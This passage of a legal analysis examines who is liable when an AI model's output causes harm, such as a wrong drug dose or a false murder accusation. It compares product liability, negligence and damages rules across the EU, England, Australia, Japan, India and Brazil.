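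Even a breach of the duty to mitigate systemic risks might not help an individual claimant. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to risks that have a significant impact on the EU market because of a model's reach or its effects on matters such as public health. One mistaken dose is hard to fit within that definition, but a flaw that leads a model to recommend dangerous doses to users across Europe fits much better. An injured user could then argue that the duty to protect public health was also meant to protect him.

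The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI as voluntary, so departing from it does not breach a mandatory requirement. A court could still consult the code when deciding what safety the public may expect. A product can be defective even if its developer complies with the AI Act, because Article 7 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive also protects expectations that go beyond the legal minimum.

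### Defences and control over updates

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under recital 52, the court considers the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying it had not read the research.

How the claimant describes the defect strongly affects both his case and the developer's defence. If he complains that the model invents facts, the developer cannot claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, but it can reply that the public knows models make mistakes and is not entitled to expect otherwise. If he identifies a narrower flaw, such as confusing milligrams with micrograms for one group of drugs, he can more easily show that the model was unacceptably dangerous. The developer may then have a better argument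 that no reasonable amount of testing would have found the flaw. That argument still seems weak for common drugs, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the flaw, not on whether looking for it was worth the cost.

A developer's continuing control over a model weakens the defence further. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, but Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that discoveries after release count. If a hosted model is released in January, complaints reveal a flaw in March, and the man takes the wrong dose in June, the developer should not be able to argue that nobody knew of the flaw in January. Member states may also keep existing rules that exclude the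 defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of product in the public interest.

Manufacturers have a separate defence if the defect probably arose after release. This defence is of little use for hosted AI, because Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Article 11(2) limits only this defence, although A&O Shearman suggest that a manufacturer also loses the defence of undiscoverability if a safety update could have fixed the problem. The difference is small in practice, because a company can rarely fix a defect that nobody can discover.

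A developer that supplies only the model has another defence. As a component maker, it is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a copy of the original model and testing it alongside the customised one. If only the customised model recommends dangerous doses, they would attribute the fault to the customisation. This is a sensible way to separate the two companies' contributions, provided the tests resemble real use. An original model can pass a standard medical test and still have a flaw that appears only in longer conversations with worried patients.

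### Causation in English law

English law has no equivalent set of presumptions for a negligence claim over a chatbot. The claimant normally has to show that, more likely than not, the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. In the dosing case, that means showing that the assistant would probably not have given the dangerous answer if the company had taken reasonable care.

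The UKJT thinks courts can often answer such questions by experiment. A&O Shearman describe simulations that compare different inputs or safeguards. Answers vary, so a single run would prove little, but many runs can show how often each answer appears. Suppose a version without reasonable safeguards gives the dangerous dose in 80 of 1,000 runs, and a version with them does so in 2. If the man received that dose, the missing safeguards account for about 78 in 80 of the answers that give it, or 97.5%. The comparison works only if somebody kept the old version and knows its settings.

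If the company had a duty to keep those records and did not, the court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the company's critically. Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). It applies only when the defendant's own breach of duty made the facts hard to prove, so it would not affect a company that had no duty to keep the records.

In its final statement, the UKJT added a discussion of "material contribution to damage". According to Mishcon de Reya, this applies when several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient on its own. For example, three factories might carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, where the waste from any two would have killed the fish. Each factory can say that the fish would have died without its waste, but a court can hold all three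 liable. In the UKJT's example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, the discharges from two plants together exceed a pollution threshold. If both discharges were needed to exceed it, the ordinary test would already make each plant liable.

Mandagere reads the UKJT as limiting material contribution to cases with several wrongdoers. English courts have sometimes applied it more widely. In *Bailey v Ministry of Defence* (2008), a patient was too weak to stop herself choking, partly because of negligent care and partly because of an illness that was nobody's fault. According to New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008), the Court of Appeal allowed her claim because the negligence had made more than a negligible contribution, even though medical science could not show that she would have escaped injury without it.

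The doctrine of material contribution will rarely decide a case about a wrong dose. If a developer carelessly released a model that invents doses and a deployer carelessly failed to add a check, proper care by either might have prevented the injury, so the claimant would often meet the ordinary "but for" test against both. The doctrine also does not create a duty of care, and establishing that duty is the main obstacle to suing a developer that only supplied the model.

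### A flaw that raises injuries from 100 to 160

Suppose 100 people a year injure themselves after asking an assistant about doses. Some misread correct answers, and others receive wrong answers that even a careful developer could not have prevented. The model then develops a flaw, and the number rises to 160, with no change in how many people use the assistant or what they ask.

The flaw caused 60 of the 160 injuries, or 37.5%. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, there is a 37.5% chance that the flaw injured any given victim. Nobody can show on these figures alone that the flaw was more likely than not the cause, so all 160 claims fail, although the flaw injured 60 people. If the 100 injuries from other causes stayed constant, the total would have to exceed 200 before the odds favoured each claimant. At 210, the flaw would account for 110 injuries, or about 52%. If a court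 accepted the statistics as proof, all 210 victims could win, including the 100 whom the flaw did not harm.

Material contribution does not solve this, because the flaw either produced a particular person's dangerous answer or played no part in it. The rule in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) would help more. The House of Lords allowed workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to succeed by showing that an employer had materially increased their risk, since science could not identify which exposure was responsible. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule where the exposure had increased the risk by only 18%, far less than the 60% here. According to the Mills & Reeve summary of the UKJT statement, the rule could in principle extend to AI. Courts have good reason to hesitate to extend it where a log could have shown what happened,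 because *Fairchild* dealt with a gap in scientific knowledge rather than missing records.

Under the Directive, the 160 victims would first have to prove that the flaw made the model defective. Article 10(3) would then require the court to presume causation if their injuries were "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Overdoses are consistent with a flaw that produces excessive doses. The developer could cite recital 47, which refers to damage typically caused by the defect, and argue that 37.5% is not typical. But the wording of Article 10(3), which is binding, favours the victims, since an injury can be consistent with a defect even if most similar injuries have other causes.

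The victims could instead rely on Article 10(4), which requires them to show that a causal link is likely. A 37.5% chance may not be enough, because a court could reasonably read "likely" as more than half. The victims would have some room to argue otherwise, since Recital 48 refers to "a likely cause" rather than the most likely one.

If the court does presume causation, the developer can argue that there is a 62.5% chance that something else caused each injury. The Directive gives the developer a right to rebut the presumption but does not set the standard of proof for doing so. In a country where the developer must disprove causation on the balance of probabilities, 62.5% could be enough, and the victims would lose again. In a country where it must convince the judge to a high degree of certainty, 62.5% would not be enough, and the developer could be liable to all 160 victims.

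Evidence about an individual case could change either result. A log showing the milligram error would make a victim's case much stronger than the statistics alone would, and a log showing a correct answer would defeat it. The presumption therefore matters most when the logs are missing, and it gives a developer that expects to win most cases a reason to keep logs.

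## Strict liability for software and services outside the EU

Under the EU's new rules, someone injured by a model's output may be able to sue the developer without proving that anyone was careless. In other countries, this depends mostly on how an older statute defines "product", "goods" or "service". Lawmakers usually wrote these definitions with physical things in mind, so a model that runs on a remote server is hard to classify.

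### England's Consumer Protection Act 1987

Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable for death, personal injury and some damage to private property. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Section 45 adds that goods include substances, growing crops, things attached to land, and ships, aircraft and vehicles. Neither definition mentions software. The list in section 45 is not exhaustive, so a court could add to it, but the fact that Parliament named electricity separately suggests that it thought of goods as physical objects.

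The best-known English discussion comes from a contract case, *St Albans v ICL* (1996), in which a council had bought faulty software for managing a local tax. In a remark that did not decide the case, Sir Iain Glidewell suggested in the Court of Appeal that a disk containing a program counts as goods but the program alone does not. If he is right, the same faulty program is a product when it arrives on a disk but not when the buyer downloads it, which makes little sense as a rule about safety.

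The EU Court of Justice took a broader view in *Software Incubator v Computer Associates* (2021), a British case about a sales agent's compensation. It held that supplying software by download, with a permanent licence, could be a sale of goods. The ruling would not help the injured man much, because the court was interpreting a different law and a chatbot user receives no permanent copy of the software.

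The UKJT also doubts that a court would class a hosted chatbot as goods, according to Mills & Reeve, so the man would have to prove negligence against both the developer and the deployer.

He would have a better claim if a home-care robot had handed him the wrong number of pills, because a robot is plainly goods. But he would probably have to sue the robot's maker rather than the model's developer. The Act covers components only if they are products themselves, and a developer that sent its model to the robot's maker over the internet could argue that it never supplied any goods. If that argument succeeded, the robot's maker would be strictly liable for the model's mistake, while the developer would be liable only in negligence.

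### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing the 1987 Act. Its terms of reference for the review, *Product Liability* (2025), describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission opened a public consultation on 8 October 2026.

According to the Law Commission's project page, *Product liability*, the proposed definition of a product would include software and AI systems, whether supplied on a physical medium, inside another product or over the internet. It would also include the design features of social media and other online platforms, which the EU Directive does not mention. A new definition of "supply" would cover downloads and other digital delivery. These changes would remove the distinction between software on a disk and downloaded software, and make it much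 harder for a developer that licenses its model to a deployer to argue that it never supplied a product. The proposals would also clarify who is liable after a substantial modification, which matters to companies that fine-tune other companies' models.

The Law Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a way to share the risk when proof is exceptionally difficult. Claimants could recover for destroyed or corrupted data, and psychiatric harm would have its own rules. The main proposals would do little for the outsider or the taxpayer, because they do not extend compensation to damaged reputations or pure economic loss.

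The Commission would keep the Act's existing defences, with updates for digital products. The way it updates one defence matters a great deal to AI developers. The 1987 Act excuses a producer if makers of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. On its wording, this is more generous than the EU defence, which depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A developer might escape liability in England by showing that no company in the industry would have run the test that revealed the flaw.

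The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law, and there is some political interest in doing so. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult on who should be liable for such breaches, building on the Law Commission's review. Neither development commits the government to strict liability for a chatbot's answers.

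### Australia's definition of goods

The Australian Consumer Law avoids the main difficulty in English law because its definition of goods expressly includes computer software. The law also covers components. A manufacturer that supplies goods with a safety defect is strictly liable to anyone the defect injures, even if that person did not buy the goods. Goods have a safety defect if they are not as safe as people generally are entitled to expect.

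It is less clear whether using software on someone else's computer counts as receiving goods. In *ACCC v Valve (No 3)* (2016), the Federal Court of Australia held that a company selling video games online had supplied goods, even though customers downloaded the games under a licence. But those customers ran the games on their own machines, while the injured man sends a question to a server and gets text back. The developer could argue that it used its software to provide a service, as an accountant might use a spreadsheet. The injured man would reply that he operated the software himself and that its location made no difference to him.

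If a developer only supplies the model, strict liability could be easier to establish when the deployer downloads it, because the developer has then delivered something that looks like software. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and answers the deployer's requests has a better argument that it supplies a service. This would be an odd result, because the developer has far more control over a model it hosts, and in negligence law that control would be a reason to expect more care. The developer of a downloaded model might still argue that the numbers in the model are more like data than a program, since the judge in *Valve* distinguished programs, which give a computer instructions, from data such as music. That argument is weak if the developer supplies the model together with the code that runs it.

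The Australian Consumer Law does not treat a donation as a supply for these purposes unless its purpose is promotional. A free version of an assistant that encourages people to buy a subscription would probably qualify, but a model that a university gives away might not.

If an Australian court classified the assistant as a service, the man would lose this claim but might have another. A business that supplies services to a consumer guarantees that they will be reasonably fit for any purpose the consumer has made known, unless the consumer did not rely, or could not reasonably rely, on the business's skill. He would not have to prove carelessness. The guarantee is not limited to physical harm, so the taxpayer could also use it if she had paid for the assistant and told it what she needed. In either case, the business could argue that a warning about errors made reliance unreasonable. The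 guarantee binds only the business that supplied the consumer, so it would rarely help in a claim against a developer whose model is used in another company's assistant.

The Australian government has not treated these doubts as urgent. In 2024 the Treasury consulted on how the consumer law applies to AI, including the line between goods and services, and in 2025 it concluded that the law was broadly adequate. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government chose to rely mainly on existing laws and did not go ahead with the mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI it had proposed a year earlier.

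### Japan's requirement of a movable thing

The developer has its clearest defence in Japan, where the Product Liability Act of 1994 covers only manufactured or processed movable property. Under the Civil Code, only tangible things can be movable property, so the Act does not cover software alone. But Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency accepts that a physical product can be defective because of the software inside it, so the maker of the home-care robot could be strictly liable.

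On the ordinary reading, the model's developer would not be liable under the Act, which imposes liability on those who manufacture, process or import a product, or put their name on it. The developer has made nothing tangible. It might still be liable if its branding on the robot made it look like the manufacturer. When the Act applies, it covers damage to business property as well as private property, unlike the EU Directive.

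For a chatbot's answer, the injured man would have to prove intent or negligence under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code. The government's AI Guidelines for Business, first published in 2024, make separate recommendations for companies that develop AI, provide it to others, or use it in their work. The guidelines are not binding, but they may influence what a court expects of a careful developer, and a claimant could cite a recommendation that a developer had ignored. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created no new right to compensation. That year the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry also convened a study group on how existing civil liability rules apply to AI, which suggests that Japan is more interested in clarifying fault liability than in replacing it.

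### India's manufacturers, sellers and service providers

India's Consumer Protection Act 2019 sets separate liability rules for manufacturers, sellers and "product service providers". A manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect, a defective design, inadequate instructions or a breach of an express warranty, and the claimant generally does not have to prove negligence. A seller that did not make the product is liable in narrower circumstances, for example if it altered the product, had substantial control over its design, or sold it when nobody could identify the manufacturer. A product service provider is liable for harm from faulty service, negligence or a failure to warn.

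A chatbot fits none of these categories easily. The Act defines a product as an article, goods, substance or raw material that may be in a "gaseous, liquid, or solid state", and a model is in none of these states. The man could cite *Tata Consultancy Services v Andhra Pradesh* (2004), in which the Supreme Court of India treated standard software on disks as goods, but that was a sales tax case about software on a physical medium. The category for service providers covers only someone who provides a service in respect of a product, such as a company that repairs lifts, so it does not cover the assistant's developer if the assistant is not a product.

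The man could instead use the Act's general rules on deficient services. He would have to identify a standard set by law or contract and show that the assistant's performance fell short of it, but he might not have to prove carelessness. These rules exclude free services, so they would not normally cover a free chatbot. They are also better suited to a claim against the company he paid than to one against the supplier of its model.

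The taxpayer also has a reason to prefer a claim for deficient service, because compensation can include financial loss, whereas India's product liability rules exclude commercial and economic loss. Classifying the assistant as a service could therefore help users in India who paid for it but hurt those who did not.

### Brazil's rule for products and services

In Brazil the injured man could bring a strict liability claim whether the court classified the software as a product or a service. Article 12 of the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and Article 14 does the same for providers of defective services. Both define a defect by the safety that can be expected, much as EU law does. The Code's definition of a product includes intangible goods. A ruling that a chatbot is a service, like the one in Hangzhou, would have ended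 a strict liability claim in China, but in Brazil it would only move the claim from Article 12 to Article 14.

A free chatbot would probably count too. The Code refers to services supplied for remuneration, but in a 2012 case about Google's search engine, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice held that indirect earnings were enough. The Code also protects bystanders harmed by a defective product or service, so the man could sue even if a relative had asked the question and passed on the dose.

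His case against a developer that only supplied the model is stronger than in most other countries. Article 12 covers Brazilian and foreign manufacturers even if they never deal with the consumer. Under Article 25, when a defective component causes the harm, its maker and the company that built it into the product are jointly liable. The developer could argue that it provides a business service to the deployer and has no relationship with consumers. That argument might help if a court applied only Article 14, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code's treatment of component makers.

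The man would still lose if the developer proved that there was no defect or that the harm was exclusively the fault of the consumer or a third party. The developer could argue that there was no defect because nobody expects every answer from a chatbot to be right. It could also blame the deployer if the deployer had given the model an outdated list of drug doses. But a judge can reverse the burden of proof in a consumer's favour if the claim is plausible or the consumer is at a disadvantage, and a patient facing an AI company is likely to qualify.

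Brazilian courts have also been reluctant to accept the defence that nobody could have discovered the danger. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice held a drug company liable to a woman who had become a compulsive gambler while taking its medicine for Parkinson's disease. The risk became apparent only later, but the court treated it as part of the manufacturer's business. An AI developer that could not have predicted a particular failure would therefore have a weaker defence in Brazil than in England.

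Brazil's Code also covers more kinds of harm. Consumers can claim for financial and non-financial damage, and courts have applied Article 14 to banks whose customers lost money to fraud. The taxpayer could argue that the assistant's bad advice was a similar defect, although losing money to a thief fits the ordinary idea of an unsafe service better than paying too much tax does. The man the assistant called a fraudster could claim as a bystander to a defective service and seek compensation for damage to his reputation. If the court accepted that, he would not have to prove the developer was careless.

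### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Congress has been considering a general AI law, bill 2338/2023. The original version would have made suppliers and operators strictly liable for damage from high-risk systems and presumed them at fault for damage from other systems. The Senate replaced those rules, then approved the bill on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, 2024) and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

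Under the Senate's text, the Consumer Code continues to govern damage within consumer relationships, and the Civil Code and special laws govern other cases. Outside consumer law, a court would decide which liability rule applies by considering how autonomous and risky the system was and what kinds of company were involved. It would have to reverse the burden of proof if the victim was in a weak position or if the way the system worked made proof excessively difficult.

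The injured man would therefore keep his strict liability claim, and he could get the burden of proof reversed more easily. The bill would make more difference to a business that suffers a loss because of a model it licensed. Its claim might depend on fault, and the business cannot predict from the criteria of autonomy and risk which rule a judge will choose.

The Chamber has not finished its own version. Its special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting the text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). If the deputies change the bill, it has to return to the Senate, so the liability rules could change again.

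Later that month the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a separate bill on the rights of consumers who use AI. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) lists duties of transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits for discrimination. These duties could matter in a liability case even without a new right to damages, because the Consumer Code already makes inadequate information about risks a ground for liability.

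### The five countries compared

The table covers cases in which an injured user sues the developer of a model that runs in the cloud. The last column lists the harms that each country's strict liability rules cover when they apply.

| Country | Does a cloud-hosted model count? | Must the user prove fault? | Harms under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Probably not | Yes | Death, injury, damage to private property |
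| Australia | Unclear, although software is goods | No, if a court treats the model as goods | Death, injury, damage to household goods and private buildings |
| Japan | No | Yes | Death, injury, damage to private or business property |
| India | Probably not | Usually, unless he paid the developer for a deficient service | Death, injury, property damage and related distress |
| Brazil | Yes, as a product or a service | No | Physical, financial and non-financial harm |

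## Damages when millions of people receive the same faulty output

Suppose an assistant tells 2 million users the same wrong dose of a drug. Most of them are unharmed because they never take the drug, they notice the mistake, or the wrong dose doesn't hurt them. One in 10,000, or 200 people, are injured, and each loses €50,000, for a total of €10 million. If every user who received the answer could claim €100 instead, the developer would owe €200 million, almost all of it to people who were not hurt.

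Ordinary tort law in most countries allows recovery of the €10 million but not the €200 million. Lawyers have tried several theories to recover more, mostly in cases about drugs, asbestos and personal data. Small uniform awards under data protection law could add up to a total that large, but they are not suited to a case about a wrong dose. Brazil's collective moral damages might suit such a case, but the money goes to a public fund.

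### Adding up individual injuries

If 2 million people receive the same faulty output and 200 of them are injured, damages of €10 million are the sum of 200 ordinary claims. Each injured user recovers their own losses, whether they sue under the Product Liability Directive or in negligence. Their damages do not increase because the developer also endangered the other 1,999,800 people.

If expert evidence about the model costs €1 million, nobody will pay for it to win €50,000, but 200 claimants could share it for €5,000 each. They would first have to find one another. If the faulty answer was about pills, for example, the company running the assistant may know which accounts received it, but has no list of who took the pills. Each claimant must also prove that the answer caused their harm.

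If the developer only supplied the model, the 200 victims may have used assistants from 50 different deployers. The developer is then the only defendant they have in common, so a joint claim against it makes more sense than separate small claims against the deployers. In the EU they could sue it as a component maker, but in England they would first have to establish a duty of care.

A faulty output can reach millions of people and still have few victims. If 2 million people read a model's output that falsely calls a man a fraudster, the readers have no claim, and he has one, probably for a larger sum than if only a few people had read it.

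### Small awards under data protection law

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for "non-material damage", such as distress, when a company breaks the regulation. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) sets out the current conditions. A man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked 13 days later for the data the company held on him, and claimed at least €1,000 when it refused. The court held that a claimant must prove actual damage and a causal link as well as a breach. The damage can be very small, and national courts may not set a minimum level of seriousness. Losing control of one's data can count as damage, but a fear that others will misuse the data counts only if it is well founded.

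Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already put a figure on such damage in a case about Facebook, Bundesgerichtshof (2024). Between January 2018 and September 2019, unknown people entered random telephone numbers into Facebook's contact-finding tool and collected the matching profiles. In April 2021, data on about 533 million users appeared online. One of these users sued for at least €1,000. The Regional Court in Bonn awarded him €250, but the appeal court in Cologne awarded nothing because he had not shown any concrete harm.

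The Federal Court of Justice overturned the Cologne decision. It held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can itself be damage, without misuse, anxiety or any other consequence. It sent the case back to Cologne with guidance on the amount. A judge should consider how sensitive the data is, how many people could see it and for how long, and whether the victim can regain control, for instance by changing a telephone number. About €100 would be acceptable in a case like this one, while a single-digit sum would probably be too low. If all 533 million users could claim €100, the total would be €53.3 billion.

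These awards only compensate, so judges may not increase them even if the company acted deliberately or broke several rules at once. Claimants must also show that they actually lost control of their data. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) gives the example of data left on an unsecured server, which nobody may ever have downloaded. The Regional Court of Erfurt had asked the EU Court of Justice whether a short-term loss of control alone is enough, but DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, reports that the reference was withdrawn in February 2026. *Brillen Rottler* answers most of that question.

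None of this gives people a claim for merely reading a false answer. The Facebook users lost control of information about themselves, whereas the 2 million users received false information about a drug. Someone who had told the assistant his weight and medical history might argue that its tailored advice was his personal data. But a mistake about the drug is not an inaccuracy in his data, and even if he established a breach, he would have to prove it harmed him. The €100 from the Facebook case therefore does not support the €200 million.

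### The false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Data protection law helps much more when the false answer is about the person complaining. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and trying to kill a third, and sentenced to 21 years in prison. Holmen has not sued, despite that headline. The Austrian campaign group noyb (2025) filed a complaint for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had breached the GDPR's accuracy rule in Article 5(1)(d).

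Holmen would have no libel claim in England if nobody else saw the answer, but the GDPR's accuracy rule applies regardless of how many people read the data. OpenAI could reply that Article 5 requires only "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data, and that it cannot check every sentence its model might produce. That argument is stronger for the first false answer than for one that ChatGPT repeats after a complaint.

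In its complaint, noyb asks the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model. The Irish Data Protection Commission had become the lead authority by June 2025, according to noyb's record, and noyb still listed the case as pending about 20 months after the filing. An earlier noyb complaint about ChatGPT's inaccurate data, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, reached a complaint-handling unit at the Irish authority in January 2025 and was also still pending 19 months after it was filed.

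Even if Holmen won, he would have to bring a separate claim in court to get compensation. Damage to his reputation, or a well-founded fear that neighbours would read the story, would be a better basis for that claim than "loss of control", since he never had control over a conviction that did not exist. In *Brillen Rottler*, the court also held that claimants get nothing if they handed over their data in order to manufacture a claim. A man who pressed a chatbot with leading questions until it accused him of a crime, just to demand compensation, would probably fail for a similar reason.

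It would be hard to turn Holmen's complaint into a mass claim. A model may invent stories about thousands of people, but each story is different, and most of the people will never learn of theirs. A court could not easily award the same sum to someone the model called a murderer and someone whose birthday it got wrong. If the developer had only supplied the model, the claimant would also have to show that the developer was responsible for processing his data in the deployer's assistant. Article 82(4) would then help him, because when several companies are responsible for damage from the same processing, it makes each of them liable for the full amount.

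### Damages for a raised risk or a lost chance

Suppose an AI model gives 2 million users the same wrong dose, and 200 of them are injured and lose €50,000 each. All 2 million might claim €100 each because the wrong dose exposed them to danger, even if they weren't injured. Each user faced a one in 10,000 risk of losing €50,000, so fair compensation for the risk is €5, one-twentieth of the claim. Paying €5 to every user would total €10 million, the same as compensating the 200 injured users for their losses. If the company had to pay for both the risk and the injuries, it would pay for the same harm twice.

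Common-law courts generally do not compensate for risk alone. In *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007), the House of Lords rejected claims by workers whose exposure to asbestos had left harmless scars on their lungs. It held that neither their higher risk of serious disease nor their anxiety about it counted as damage. The Court of Appeal for Ontario took the same view in *Palmer v Teva Canada* (2024), a proposed class action over blood-pressure pills contaminated with substances that might cause cancer. Those patients faced a longer uncertainty than most users of the assistant would, because cancer can take decades to appear. An overdose usually causes symptoms within hours or days, and a user who is unharmed after that has no remaining risk to base a claim on.

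English law treats the related idea of a lost chance differently depending on what the claimant lost. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a cancer diagnosis and cut the patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords refused compensation by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived ten years even with a prompt diagnosis. But in *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company could recover from its solicitors for a lost chance to negotiate better contract terms. The taxpayer in the running example is closer to that company. If the assistant's advice made her miss a deadline for tax relief that the authorities might or might not have granted, she could claim a share of the relief, provided she established that the developer or deployer owed her a duty.

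French courts are more generous and also compensate lost chances in medical cases. A patient who received a wrong answer from an AI health assistant and went to hospital too late could claim a percentage of the loss. But the patient must have lost a real chance of avoiding harm, so the theory would not help users who never took the drug.

### Sharing uncertain losses among victims or companies

Proportional liability applies to people who were certainly injured but cannot prove what injured them. In the earlier example, a flaw raised the number of injuries from 100 to 160, and nobody could say which 60 people it had hurt. Under proportional liability, a court would award each of the 160 people 37.5% (60/160) of their loss. If each person lost €50,000, each would receive €18,750, and the developer would pay €3 million in total, the cost of the 60 injuries it caused.

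The Dutch Supreme Court took this approach in *Nefalit v Karamus* (2006). A worker who smoked and had breathed asbestos dust died of lung cancer, and an expert estimated a 55% chance that asbestos was responsible. His employer had to pay 55% of the loss. The House of Lords also divided liability according to risk in *Barker v Corus* (2006), but Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma within months and made each negligent employer liable in full. Under proportional liability, the developer pays the right total but every individual payment is wrong, since the 60 real victims receive too little and the other 100 should receive nothing. The Dutch court called for restraint in using proportional liability in a later case, *Fortis v Bourgonje* (2010).

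A different Dutch ruling helps victims who know what injured them but not who made it. Doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and it caused cancer and other illnesses in some of their daughters. By the time the daughters fell ill, few could find out which company's pills their mothers had taken. On 9 October 1992 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a daughter could sue any manufacturer that had wrongfully put DES on the market at the relevant time, and claim her whole loss from it. The manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that its pills had not caused her illness. California's Supreme Court had limited each company's liability to its share of the market in 1980, but the Dutch court declined to do so.

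Someone harmed by an AI output could use the DES ruling if the deployer switched between models from several developers and kept no record of which one had answered. A developer could not avoid liability merely because it supplied the model and did not run the assistant, since the DES manufacturers had not dealt with the mothers either. But the victim would have to show that every developer they blame was legally at fault for a dangerous model, and that one of those models caused the injury. The ruling would not help if the victim may have misread a correct answer. It would rarely matter for well-run services, because their logs show which model answered.

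### Taking the developer's profits

When losses are small or hard to prove, claimants sometimes ask for the defendant's profits instead. The Supreme Court of Canada largely ruled this out in *Atlantic Lottery v Babstock* (2020). Two people had brought a class action over video gambling machines that they called deceptive and dangerously addictive. They asked only for what the lottery company had earned, and did not try to prove that any player had lost money or become ill. The court struck out the claim. Negligence is not a wrong until it causes damage, so unharmed users have no basis for claiming profits. In England too, claimants can seek profits for some wrongs, such as breach of confidence, but not for ordinary negligence.

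Some other countries let courts base an award on the defendant's profits in limited cases. Under Article 6:104 of the Dutch Civil Code, a judge may set a victim's damages at all or part of the defendant's profit. German associations can ask a court to take the profits a company made from deliberate unfair practices against large numbers of customers, but the money goes to the federal budget. In the dosing example, a Dutch judge would still have to find that the user had probably suffered some damage, and the German rule would require a deliberate unfair practice, not just a model's error.

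The sums might also disappoint the claimants. If a developer earns one cent per answer, 2 million answers that gave a wrong dose brought in €20,000. A court could reach a larger figure by counting what the developer saved by leaving out a safety check, but it is hard to determine how much of that saving to attribute to one flaw in a model that does thousands of other things.

### Brazil's collective moral damages

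Under Brazilian law, a company can be liable for harm to a community as well as to its members. The Public Civil Action Act of 1985 lets public prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and established associations claim "collective moral damages" for harm to the community without naming any individual victim. The award goes to a public fund for purposes such as consumer and environmental protection, and injured people can still bring their own claims.

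For the 2 million users, this theory is the most likely to cost a developer more than the €10 million. The judge has discretion over the amount, so no formula requires or rules out €200 million. However, the Superior Court of Justice has reserved these awards for serious and unjustified attacks on shared community values. Knowingly leaving dangerous doses online for months might qualify, but an error that the company fixed the same day probably would not.

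Brazil has another way to prevent a company from benefiting when victims don't file claims. After a collective judgment for consumers, each victim must come forward and prove a loss. If too few have done so after a year, given the seriousness of the damage, the bodies entitled to sue can collect money for the public fund. Suppose only 20 of the 200 injured users claimed their €50,000 each. The developer would owe them €1 million, and a court could order it to pay more into the fund to account for the other victims. Since Brazil's Consumer Code also makes component manufacturers liable, a developer that only supplied the model could have to make both payments.

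### Who can sue for the group

Collective procedures let one claimant sue on behalf of many people, but they do not create new rights to compensation. They matter most when each loss is small. If an AI assistant's wrong tax advice cost 200,000 people €30 each, the total loss would be €6 million, but hardly any of them would sue alone.

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, in force in national law since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved non-profit bodies, mainly consumer associations, seek injunctions and compensation. These bodies can sue over breaches of the EU laws listed in the Directive's annex, including the GDPR, the product liability rules and the AI Act. The list does not include general negligence or defamation, but states may allow representative actions for claims outside it. Each state decides whether consumers must join a claim for compensation (opt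 in) or are included unless they leave (opt out), but people who live in another country must always opt in. States may let outside investors fund cases if the investors do not steer them against the consumers' interests. The losing side normally pays the costs, and the Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

Germany's collective actions are opt-in, and claimants can register until three weeks after the final hearing. A funder may take no more than 10% of the proceeds, which makes it hard to attract one. The claims must also be essentially alike. Claims for a flat €100 each easily meet that requirement, but claims over 200 overdoses that caused different injuries may not.

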